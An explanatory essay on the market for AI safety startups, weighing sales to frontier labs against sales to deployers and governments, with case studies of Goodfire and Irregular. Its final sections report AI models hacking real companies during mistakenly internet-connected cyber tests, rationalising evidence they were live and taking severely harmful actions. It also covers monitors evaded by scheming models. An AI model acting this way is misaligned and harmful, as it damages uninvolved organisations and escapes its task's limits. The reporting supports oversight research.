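# Whether AI safety startups should sell to frontier labs or to deployers and governments

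## The buyers of AI safety products and what they buy

An AI safety startup is a young for-profit company whose product makes AI systems safer or tests whether they are safe. Some attack models to find their weak points. Others sell software that monitors AI agents, or certify and insure businesses that use agents. Their possible customers are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models; deployers, which use or build on models that someone else trained; the insurers that cover deployers; and government institutes, the public bodies that test or study advanced AI. A startup with a dozen employees can seldom serve them all, so its founders have to decide whom to serve first.

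The trade in AI safety products is only a few years old. In late 2023, Eric Ho, who had just left RippleMatch, the recruiting company he co-founded, posted *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a list of eleven businesses he hoped somebody would start. He named frontier labs as likely buyers mainly for red-teaming, evaluation and expert data labelling. He would have sold most of the rest to companies that deploy language models. Based on finance and cybersecurity, he guessed that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go on risk and compliance. The list also included interpretability software, which shows how a model works inside, though he thought it was early for that. Ho then co-founded Goodfire, which sells interpretability software. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, which Goodfire published in April 2025, says the company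 was founded less than a year earlier.

Early founders found a smaller market than Ho had forecast. Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup* (January 2025), he wrote that his company sold mainly to researchers, and that customers across the field were often researchers or government staff. That made the market small, since academics are numerous but have little money. His first large customer came largely through introductions from the AI safety community, and his second through Y Combinator's network. His solution to the small market was to charge more, because he reasoned that a buyer with no other supplier will haggle before walking away.

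Goodfire raised $7 million from investors in 2024 and $50 million in April 2025. In February 2026, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

### Who signs the contract

There are perhaps a dozen frontier labs, even if the list extends beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to include Meta and Chinese developers such as Moonshot. The buyer inside a lab is usually a safety or security team that needs to find out what a new model can do, and how its safeguards fail, before its public release. Eric Ho's impression in 2023 was that labs wanted only red-teaming, evaluations and data labelling from outside suppliers. He called this a small market, though one in which each customer might be worth a lot.

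There are probably many thousands of deployers, though nobody keeps a reliable count. They include banks with chatbots on their websites and software companies whose coding agents run on rented models. The head of security, the compliance department or the engineers who own the product approve the purchase. They mostly worry about ordinary failures, such as a leak of customer data, a wrong answer that a court treats as a promise, or an agent that deletes the wrong files. When Goodfire announced its first funding round, it cited a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence from unintended model behaviour. Goodfire chose that figure with a product to sell, and the figure does not separate nuisances from disasters, but it gives some idea why deployers have budgets for AI safety products.

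Insurers sell policies to deployers, and their underwriters need evidence of how often an AI system goes wrong so they can set the price and terms of cover. An insurer can pay for that evidence itself or require the deployer to get it as a condition of cover. There are thousands of insurers worldwide, but far fewer have much experience writing policies specifically for AI.

There are about as few government institutes as frontier labs. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An international network of these institutes had ten members when it formed in November 2024, counting the European Union as one. The institutes need test sets, software and specialists who are hard to find so that governments can judge models for themselves. The officials who sign the contracts must follow public procurement rules, so selling to them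 takes longer than selling to a company.

Another kind of buyer is the specialist developer, such as a research institute that trains its own model of genomes. It fits none of these groups because it is neither a frontier lab nor building on someone else's model. People rarely mention specialist developers when they discuss the market for AI safety, but these buyers matter a good deal to Goodfire.

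### What each product requires

AI safety products differ in how much of an AI system the vendor needs access to, which limits who can buy each one, whatever its price.

In red-teaming, the vendor tries, by hand and with automated prompts, to make a model do what its operator forbids. This requires the least of buyers, who need only a working system. Ho therefore expected both labs and ordinary companies to pay for it, much as software firms pay for penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in.

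Model evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, on a chosen set of tasks. A deployer wants to know how its own application behaves, such as whether its chatbot quotes the right refund policy and still does so after the underlying model changes. The deployer can provide everything such a test requires. Testing for dangerous abilities is also called model evaluation, but it is a different business because the models of most interest are not yet public and only the lab can give outsiders access. Even with access, outsiders have seen little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research institute GovAI in September 2026, describes third-party evaluations (tests by an organisation that is neither the developer nor a user) as having mostly been done through external interfaces before deployment.

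A lab may also run a model internally long before releasing it, and what goes wrong in that period can depend as much on the lab's own monitoring and controls as on the model. Testing the finished version comes too late to catch these problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues this and concludes that evaluators need the access of an employee. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about timing is still correct. A vendor needs the lab's consent to do this work, even if a government or donor pays for it. Ho also thought it would be hard to charge for evaluations because nonprofits were already offering them free.

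Guardrails are software filters that read each message going into or out of a model and block those that break a rule. The vendor's software has to sit in the path of these messages, so the natural buyer is whoever runs the application.

Agent monitoring covers the same traffic over a longer period. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or changing code. A monitor records the agent's actions and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, and it usually needs access only to the logs. Ho compared the product to Datadog, which monitors companies' servers. He expected a crowded field that included Datadog itself and specialist startups that had already raised roughly $50 million to $100 million. He conceded that customers would mostly be watching for mundane things. A lab could also buy monitoring for its internal agents, but it would then be showing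 the supplier its unreleased models and research code.

Certification depends more on documents and interviews than on the model. An auditor checks an organisation's practices against a written standard and issues a certificate that the organisation can show its customers. Goodfire bought such an audit and announced in May 2026 that it had a SOC 2 certification, which covers security and which business customers often require of software suppliers. Ho thought that such an auditor would have a better business than a tester of dangerous capabilities, because the testing would stay manual for some time. Insurance pays out when an AI system causes a loss. It suits deployers whose systems fail often enough, and with small enough losses, for someone to estimate the odds.

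### Interpretability tools and Goodfire's customers

Interpretability tools have the strictest access requirement of any AI safety product. A language model processes text by using billions of learned numbers, its weights, to compute intermediate values, its activations. An interpretability tool analyzes the activations to work out which concepts the model is using and why it gave a particular answer. A company that rents a closed model from a lab only sends and receives text, while the weights and activations stay on the lab's servers, so it can't give an interpretability vendor the data the tool needs.

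That leaves labs willing to open their own models to the vendor, organisations that run open-weight models (those whose developers have published the weights), and specialist developers with their own models. The work described on Goodfire's pages fits this list closely. Its February 2026 announcement names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente as partners. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a model of genomes. Prima Mente built a model of epigenetic data, the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off, and Goodfire identified a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers by examining that model's internals. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* also describes work on a model that reads heart ultrasound video and work for a robotics team. This work isn't what most people picture when they hear "AI safety", although the same methods for finding spurious reasoning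 in a heart model might find it in a chatbot.

Goodfire's researchers join a customer's team for engagements that can reach seven figures, and since the summer of 2026 the company has also sold subscriptions to Silico, an AI agent that runs interpretability experiments. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* pitches Silico to companies that are training or fine-tuning a model. Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, that the subscription costs $1,000 a month and was not yet making significant money. Its early users included Baseten, which was trying to make models cheaper to run, and Prime Intellect, which was automating the later stages of training. In 2023, Ho had sketched a business based on downloadable, probably open-source software, with charges for support and services, and Goodfire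 does still sell services.

Deployers can still buy some safety products that read a model's activations. In 2024 the Japanese internet group Rakuten wanted to keep customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from reaching the companies whose models it used. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* describes small classifiers, called probes, that read a model's activations as it processes each message and flag personal data before the message goes any further. The probes cost between 15 and 500 times less than asking a language model to judge each message, with comparable performance. Because this check happens before a message reaches the provider, it works even when the provider's model is closed. However, it does not show Rakuten what happens inside that model.

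Goodfire has relied heavily on models and data published by others for its research on large language models. In February 2026 it described how to read the activations of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot with about a trillion parameters. Balsam said Goodfire had since repeated some of its results on the larger Kimi K3. Tracing unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples requires more than a model's weights, so Goodfire used models from the nonprofit Ai2, which also publishes its training data and methods.

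Outsiders cannot easily judge whether any of this carries over to the labs' own models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's latest research but regretted that nobody could tell whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished designs, though the writer thought it reasonable that some would. Balsam answers that open models have narrowed the gap, which helps with the question of scale but does not show what a particular closed model is doing.

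The labs have meanwhile formed closer ties with Goodfire, though not as ordinary customers. Anthropic has been a shareholder since the 2025 round. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine the lab's models and safeguards from within. This arrangement gives Goodfire access, which is not the same as a sale. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the lab's AI had caused security breaches. A lab that needs a tool badly enough can try to buy the company that makes it, and if it succeeds, the tool's other customers depend on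 that lab.

### The dispute

Founders, funders and critics of AI safety startups disagree about which customers the startups should put first. Some favour frontier labs, because the labs have the most dangerous systems and few outsiders can get access to those systems except by selling to the labs. Others favour deployers, insurers and governments, because a startup that depends on a few labs for revenue may end up serving the labs' interests or being replaced by their in-house tools.

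## The arguments for each kind of customer

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a safety product matters only if it changes what someone does with a dangerous system, and that the vendor must stay in business long enough to sell it. They disagree about which customers make both more likely.

### The case for selling to labs

The argument for selling to labs assumes that the most capable models carry most of the risk of catastrophe. If so, the most important decisions are how to train, test, guard and release those models, and a handful of companies make those decisions. A contract is one way to get access to an unreleased model, and it lets the vendor report to the decision-makers while they can still make changes. On these premises, a founder who worries mainly about catastrophe should sell to labs first.

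Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, accepts most of this. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he writes that safety work can still have the most impact at the AGI companies, his term for frontier labs. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, for example by running projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. He doubts that labs racing one another will do all the necessary safety research themselves, and he thinks outsiders can add tools and bring purer incentives.

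By the summer of 2026, Hobbhahn was making Apollo's point about late testing more strongly. In a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), he wrote that external deployment was no longer the important barrier, because a clever model with the wrong goals will already do harm during training or in-house tests.

Hobbhahn also wants layers of defence on the deployment side, and he does not conclude that startups should sell only to labs. His commercial hopes depend on a much wider market. He expects hundreds of billions of agents to work in the economy and notes that IT security is about 5–10% of the IT market. Apollo now sells monitoring for coding agents.

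### Homework and credibility

*What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, by a founder of Coordinal Research, a startup that wanted to automate safety research, lists the objections that founders hear. Critics tell people who build evaluations that they are just doing the labs' work for them, that nothing they build will work on superintelligence, and that they will "safety-wash" the labs, or give them an unearned reputation for caution.

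One objection to selling to frontier labs is that the vendor may only run tests the lab would have run anyway, which saves the lab some time and money but changes little else. A more serious objection is safety-washing, where the vendor's work gives the lab a reputation for safety it hasn't earned. This does harm because the lab then faces less pressure to be careful.

The commenters who replied to the Coordinal founder disagreed widely. One wrote that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to companies that build general frontier models. Another listed Goodfire and the red-teaming company Gray Swan as clearly good for the world. Nobody offered a way to measure the harm, so a founder can't count on the AI safety community to agree about whether a given product helps.

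Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* (2026) that evaluators' dependence on labs undermines their credibility. Labs decide whether evaluators get access, when they get it and what they must keep secret. Insiders told him that they could not criticise a lab in public without losing that access. He also quotes the chief executive of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as telling an interviewer that confidentiality agreements had left METR with no formal authority to raise the alarm. As far as Alfour knew, no outside evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model. He concludes that evaluators mostly help with the labs' public relations and, worse, reverse the burden of proof, because labs carry on until someone else shows that a particular system is dangerous.

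Alfour was writing about Apollo, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which he says test the labs' models for free, using charitable and public money. The dependence he describes therefore comes from needing access to the models, and a vendor still needs that access even if someone other than the lab pays it. A vendor that bills the lab also depends on it for revenue.

Several commenters thought Alfour had overstated his case. One pointed out that the European Union, California and New York had all passed AI laws, and that evaluators had often helped pass such laws. Another argued that legislators can more easily require outside testing when competent testers already exist. These are good answers to the claim that evaluation is useless without regulation, but they don't address evaluators' silence for fear of losing access. Alfour's insiders are anonymous, and he wants donors to fund ControlAI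 instead, but the METR interview, which is on the record, supports him.

Labs can also benefit from alarming results. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, Anton Leicht observed that a finding of frightening ability also advertises a powerful product. Developers choose who gets access and which findings to feature at a model's release, so evaluators have a reason to look for dramatic capabilities. Leicht thought this drew attention away from how often a model misbehaves without prompting, which is harder to put in a headline.

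### Few buyers, all able to build

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, called labs "terrible customers" in February 2026, when another LessWrong user asked whether they would be among Goodfire's main customers (*TheManxLoiner's Shortform*). He argued that any lab buying an important technique would want it exclusively, which would leave the vendor close to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. The lab would have to pay an enormous sum to make the deal worthwhile, so it would have a strong incentive to do the work itself, and interpretability is very close to what its own researchers already do. McGrath also expected the best techniques to require big changes to how a lab trains its models. Goodfire could hardly help with those changes without revealing its methods, and the lab could then continue without Goodfire.

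McGrath's argument is strongest for techniques that change training. It applies less to tools that a lab can switch on while a model is running, and he said Goodfire might well sell labs monitoring tools of that kind. He also admitted that keeping away from labs has a drawback. A technique can't make frontier models safer until somebody uses it on them, and he had not worked out how that would happen.

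The other user replied that labs would probably try the product or form a partnership, then buy the company. OpenAI's talks about buying Goodfire a few months later suggest this was a reasonable guess. Acquisition avoids the problems of exclusivity and secrecy, but the buyer's rivals are then unlikely to remain customers.

The data-labelling company Scale AI lost business after Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, labs took work elsewhere so that Meta would not learn which data they most wanted, and Scale now does less work for them. A safety vendor with access to unreleased models knows things at least as sensitive as a lab's data priorities.

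A commenter on the Coordinal founder's post asked why labs would buy a safety solution from somebody else. Labs have better tools and more money than any new startup, and in the commenter's view they still put little effort into solving the problem.

### The case for deployers

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue for a broader market in *AI Safety Needs Startups*, an essay on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Landes works at BlueDot and Mawby is building an AI safety company, so both have an interest in the answer. They concede that markets are terrible at pricing safety. However, most use of AI happens outside the labs, in businesses, governments and consumer products, and they think a company whose software handles real traffic learns which problems there are serious, while researchers at a distance can't tell. The company's sales also show whether anyone wants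 its product, while a researcher on a grant can spend years on the wrong problem. An executive who would ignore a white paper about a risk they don't believe in still knows how to decide whether to buy a product.

Mawby and Landes compare AI safety to preventing card fraud. In a sense all fraud happens at a bank, because the bank releases the money, but each payment also passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor and a card network, where fraud may be easier to stop. A message to an AI application likewise passes through filters, routing software and logs as well as the model. When an agent acts through several outside services, each service is another place to check what the agent is doing.

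The comparison works for harms that pass through those layers, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes a customer's database. It doesn't work for the harm Hobbhahn described on X, where a model does damage inside the lab before any deployer has it and can apply filters.

Mawby and Landes partly answer this by arguing that influence can come later. Cloudflare began as a content delivery network, a service that speeds up websites, and its security decisions now affect billions of people. They also argue that governments can require safety measures once companies can buy them. Neither route gives a young vendor much say over an unreleased model, though government requirements could eventually bind labs too.

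Others doubt that selling to deployers is harmless. A reader of *The case for AGI safety products* who was considering building safety monitors worried that they might in effect be tools for making AI more reliable in commercial use. The reader suggested asking whether a lab's capabilities team that cared about safety only as a way to make money could have built the same product. Hobbhahn replied that hundreds of lab employees already work full-time on advancing frontier AI, and that a monitor which makes ordinary developers a little faster adds almost nothing to their efforts. This reply is persuasive about technical progress, but it is a weaker answer to the reader's follow-up point that better monitors make AI more profitable and so bring the labs more money.

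A commenter on the BlueDot essay went further and argued that AI's visible mistakes play an important part in slowing its development, so fixing them is dangerous. The essay's author replied that money and appeals to national security drive the AI race, regardless of what safety tools exist.

Privacy also limits the value of data from deployers. The reader who questioned Hobbhahn about monitors noted that a realistic example of a misbehaving agent might include the customer's code. The vendor could learn from such an example but might not be allowed to publish it, so other researchers would learn much less from it.

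### Public buyers

Leicht suggested that governments should be the customers. Evaluators would become ordinary for-profit suppliers that take no part in policy campaigns, while government institutes and civil society groups would hire them and decide what they test. He worried that opponents could point out that the same donors fund both the evaluators and the groups lobbying for mandatory evaluations. He also thought a similar conflict involving a for-profit company, Gray Swan, had cost SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, political support. Dan Hendrycks was involved in the company while helping to draft the bill, though he later resolved the conflict.

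If a government pays, the lab can't threaten to cancel the contract, but it may still be able to refuse access. Alfour counts the UK institute among the evaluators that depend on labs, because it partners with them and has hired senior staff from them. One of his critics replied that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street because few other people have the expertise.

### The transfer condition

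Selling to deployers reduces catastrophic risk mainly if something a startup learns from their problems carries over to more dangerous systems. Hobbhahn writes that the argument depends on this assumption, and that if too little transfers, turning research into a product is more of a distraction than a help.

Part of the assumption is that today's work will be useful on AGI. Hobbhahn expects AGI to come from something like today's methods, in which transformers, the standard design for language models, go through a great deal of pre-training and then reinforcement learning on longer and longer tasks. He expects breakthroughs in memory and continual learning, but not ones that change the basic approach. In that case, developers could adapt today's evaluation software much faster than they could write new software. A monitor might stay useful even if people could no longer follow a model's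 reasoning, because the model would still act through code and other interfaces that people can read. Hobbhahn says this should not convince anyone who thinks safety needs theoretical advances first. This part of the assumption matters just as much to a vendor that sells to labs.

Plenty of companies will pay to stop a model from leaking their data or being jailbroken (prompted into breaking its rules), but hardly any need to know whether a model inside a lab is scheming, which means secretly working towards goals of its own. Hobbhahn admits that the two sets of problems mostly don't overlap. He sees exceptions where both require the same method. For example, someone who has built a well-calibrated monitor can use it to detect a new kind of failure. In other cases one fix addresses both, as when access controls that stop a dishonest employee also restrict a misaligned model. Common problems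 also produce many more failures to learn from.

Access control is a more convincing example than monitoring. A limit on which files an agent can open works whatever the agent is trying to do. But a monitor tuned on agents that don't hide their mistakes hasn't been tuned to catch a model that knows about the monitor and hides from it. Hobbhahn still thinks monitoring is the most obvious candidate for a product that both sells and transfers, though he says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

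### Getting pulled sideways

A company can also start with a product that transfers and end up selling something else. Hobbhahn calls this getting "pulled sideways" and gives three examples.

In one scenario, a company builds safety evaluations for labs. The labs also want more profitable products, namely capability evaluations and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and receives a score. Switching to these products takes little engineering. Ocarina's *Evals and RL environments are the same thing* (2026) describes both evaluations and environments as a simulated world plus a rubric, which evaluation companies call a scoring function and environment companies call a reward function. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in the following year, more than six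 times what Goodfire raised in its largest funding round.

Another company builds safety monitors, finds that customers will pay more to use them to analyse what their models can do, and puts more of its effort into that. In Hobbhahn's remaining example, a company builds safety products for labs, finds there are too few labs to support it, and moves into products for ordinary businesses without a clear reason to think the work will transfer.

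Selling to labs therefore does not protect a startup against drift. A vendor may move into capabilities work to win more of the labs' budgets, or leave the frontier market altogether because it has so few customers. Hobbhahn also worries about motivated reasoning, including his own. A founder can nearly always argue, sometimes correctly, that a profitable detour will pay for more safety work later.

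He suggests that founders with a suitable product form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. One commenter doubted this adds much, because executives of ordinary companies can already defend costly decisions as good for the business in the long run. In the discussion of "net positive" startups, someone proposed a stronger measure, which was to sell an outsider the option to buy the company for a billion dollars so that its founders gain nothing from making it worth more than that.

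### Pivoting and coming back

The first commenter on Hobbhahn's essay thinks founders worry too much about mission drift. Many successful startups change direction at least once, and it is hard to find a first product that is both ideal for safety and easy to sell. The commenter would start with whatever customers want and build the safety product about a year later, once the company has more money and staff. Mawby and Landes similarly call mission drift "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was bad.

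This plan works only if the company succeeds, which most startups don't. Its founders must then still want to come back, have enough control to do so, and manage it before the danger arrives. Success may make the return harder, because investors and staff who joined for the profitable product will want the company to keep investing in it.

There is little evidence on whether safety companies stick to their principles. A commenter on *AI Safety Needs Startups* said they have a very bad record, but the author did not think there were enough examples to call it a pattern. The author's main example was Anthropic, which started as a safety company and now speeds up frontier AI development, but has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic is good evidence that growth can bring influence, but poor evidence that companies return to safety after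 drifting from it, because it is still building frontier models.

Goodfire fits the commenter's story better. It worked largely with specialist developers, raised $150 million, and then became one of the outside organisations examining OpenAI's models from within. But it used interpretability methods throughout, so it never moved far from this kind of work. A company that had spent the same period on customer-service software would return with money but very little relevant expertise. The pivot-and-return plan therefore works much better when Hobbhahn's transfer condition holds, even though the plan seems to avoid the need for it.

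### An invented example

Suppose a startup needs revenue of $10 million a year and could sell either to 5 labs at $2 million each or to 200 deployers at $50,000 each. Losing one customer would cut its revenue by 20% if it sold to labs, but by only 0.5% if it sold to deployers. A startup with only five customers would think hard before publishing something that one of them disliked.

A lab also has little reason to pay more than it would cost to build the product itself. If building it takes three engineers at $700,000 a year each, the limit is $2.1 million, just above the startup's price. If coding agents then cut the cost of building tenfold, the limit falls to $210,000, and five labs would bring in only $1.05 million. A deployer facing the same $210,000 cost would still rather buy the product for $50,000. But a rival vendor could also build it for $210,000 and charge less, so the deployer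 might not pay $50,000 for long.

Leverage can be written as s × p, where s is the share of total risk that depends on the customers' decisions and p is the chance that the product improves those decisions.

| Customers | s | p | Leverage (s × p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 labs | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 200 deployers | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

Labs rank higher here, even though the product is ten times as likely to change a deployer's decisions as a lab's. Deployers would rank higher if p at the labs fell below about 0.033 (0.010 / 0.30), or if the deployers' share of the risk rose above 0.03.

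The two sides disagree about both inputs. Hobbhahn's view that models can do harm before release implies a large s for labs. Mawby and Landes would give deployers a bigger share, since agents increasingly act through services that the labs don't run. The two sides disagree more sharply about p at the labs. Supporters of selling to labs think that early access gives a vendor a real chance to change decisions, while Alfour would presumably put p close to zero. The homework objection also lowers p, because a change that the lab would have made anyway doesn't count. Nobody can estimate p precisely enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.033, or one chance in 20 from one in 30.

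p could even be negative. Petersson's essay for Andon Labs describes impact as magnitude times direction, and a vendor at a lab could have plenty of magnitude in the wrong direction. If the lab used a favourable report to justify releasing a model that it would otherwise have held back, the vendor would have done harm, and more of it than a deployer's supplier could easily do.

The table also omits the chance, t, that a tool built for deployers later reaches the labs and works as well there as one built for the labs. Including it makes the deployers' total 0.010 + 0.015t, which is higher than the labs' 0.015 if t is more than a third. Someone who thinks t is that high could therefore accept every number in the table and still sell to deployers first.

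## Irregular: a security company built on contracts with labs

Irregular tests how well unreleased AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and it took its product to frontier labs first. In 2026 it listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and government agencies in Europe and the United States among those that relied on its work.

Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, who had worked at Google Research, founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. On 17 September 2025 Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and that its annual revenue had reached "millions". Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reported that the money came in two rounds a few weeks apart and that the company then had 25 employees. CNBC put its valuation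 at $450 million, and Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) repeated the figure.

### How Irregular tests a model

Many of Irregular's tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which human hackers also use for competitions and training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how they work. Irregular invents a target, such as a company with its own network, and hides secret information, called the flag, on one of the machines. The model receives a prompt explaining the scenario, then has to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it can find. Labs usually run these tests without the filters that block hacking in their public products, to find out what the model itself can do. Irregular reports the results to the lab, which may summarise them in a system card, the safety report published with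 a model.

Irregular developed SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits) to rate how hard an exercise is, because solving one means little unless people know its difficulty. An evaluator who already knows the solution scores four components from 0 to 10: how hard it is to read the code, to find the flaw, and to turn that flaw into a working attack, and how much specialist knowledge the exercise demands. A formula combines these scores into a total that stays close to the highest of the four, so one very hard step is enough to make the whole exercise hard. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve exercises that score below 4, while those that score from 7 to 8.9 require an expert.

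Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* compares the scores with results from DownUnderCTF 2023, a competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. Irregular scored 16 of the challenges, and the scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each one (on a logarithmic scale) and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it. That is a good result for a method that doesn't require a competition, although the sample is small and Irregular chose it. Irregular also concedes that two experts may score the same challenge differently, and that what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model.

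By 2026 models were solving so many isolated tasks that Irregular had begun testing them on whole operations, in which an attacker has to get in, stay hidden and move from machine to machine. It extended the scoring to match. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* gives the score of a single step as

ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)),

where c₁ to cₙ are the difficulty scores for each of the n abilities that the step might require. Subtracting n − 1 cancels out the abilities that score zero. If writing the attack scores 3.0 and staying hidden scores 1.9, the step comes to 3.2. The same formula combines the steps, and the evaluator then adds up to two points for the difficulty of planning the whole operation. Irregular tried this on a ten-step scenario based on a Russian espionage group's known methods. The hardest step scored only 3.4, which counts as easy, but the full operation scored 5.4,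 or medium.

### Results in the system cards

In 2025 Irregular tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release and found some signs of strategic planning. When the models had a target's source code, they occasionally built their own copy of the target to practise on. They also lost track of their progress and sometimes ignored key information they had found. Neither could solve hard challenges, so Irregular concluded that they posed no significant risk as tools for attack. OpenAI cited the work in the models' system card.

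This finding gave OpenAI no reason to hold the models back, and Irregular doesn't describe any change OpenAI made because of it. The case therefore can't show whether Irregular's work affects a lab's decisions, and a worrying result would be a better test of that.

Outside assessors did get real access to OpenAI's models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that they received early versions of GPT-5 and that the cybersecurity testers could try it with and without its safeguards, which no deployer could have offered them. OpenAI also says that before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models, it asked outside assessors, whom it doesn't name, to review its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and that it changed the method in response.

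OpenAI says it offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. Under the contract extracts it has published, a supplier may reuse its work in research publications only for non-commercial purposes and only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. The supplier's work and the terms of the contract are both confidential. The extracts are illustrative, and Irregular's agreement may differ, but OpenAI lists Irregular's GPT-5 assessment among the reports it reviewed before publication. It says it checks such reports for confidentiality and accuracy. Outsiders can't tell whether Irregular has found something alarming that it isn't free to publish.

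### The UK government and SOLVE

Irregular's backers also claim that it has influence beyond the labs. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, both Anthropic and the UK government use SOLVE. Irregular said the same when it announced its funding, and Calcalist listed the UK government as a client. These claims all seem to come from the company and its investor. Neither names a department or explains what the government uses SOLVE for, and no public statement from the government appears to confirm that it does.

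The most likely user of SOLVE is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models' hacking abilities itself. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks into the institute's own four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. The institute may still use SOLVE internally, but this wouldn't show that it had bought anything, because Irregular published SOLVE under a licence that lets anyone use it for free. The claim is plausible, but for now it is weak evidence that working for labs has given Irregular influence over governments.

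### An open internet connection

The clearest changes labs have made because of Irregular followed a mistake. Some machines in its exercises had internet access, although the prompts told the models there was none. Anthropic discovered this in July 2026, when it searched its old test records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while trying to solve Irregular's exercises. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it before the repository removed it about an hour later.

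Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. OpenAI (2026) then reported that one of its models had broken into a real website in the same way. Meta disclosed an incident that week, and in September Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case of its own, from January, which had gone unnoticed for more than six months. The runs in its four cases each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

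Both sides share the blame. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, and said either company could have caught it by checking the connections or reading the logs more carefully. Irregular accepted some responsibility but also pointed to the setup of its customers' software. Lahav told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

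Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the incidents reflected poor supplier management rather than what models can do, because they came from a single badly configured test environment and not from four labs separately losing control of their models. Anthropic at first took a similar view, but changed its mind after a closer study found that its models had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

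Irregular's exercises had therefore revealed something important about Mythos 5, but only by accident, and Irregular did not notice it. Anthropic now tests its models on a misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. It also requires outside partners to meet set conditions before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI promised to review its approval process for internet access and lowered safeguards in outside tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

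The way the news came out supports the worry that vendors keep quiet about their customers. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular would not say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. A spokesperson said only that the investigation was continuing. Irregular later confirmed that it had told all the affected developers in late July, so it already knew about Google when it declined to answer. A security firm would normally let its client disclose such incidents, and Irregular's contract may have required it to. But the public learned of Google's incidents only when Google was ready to confirm them, about seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

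### Growth since the breaches

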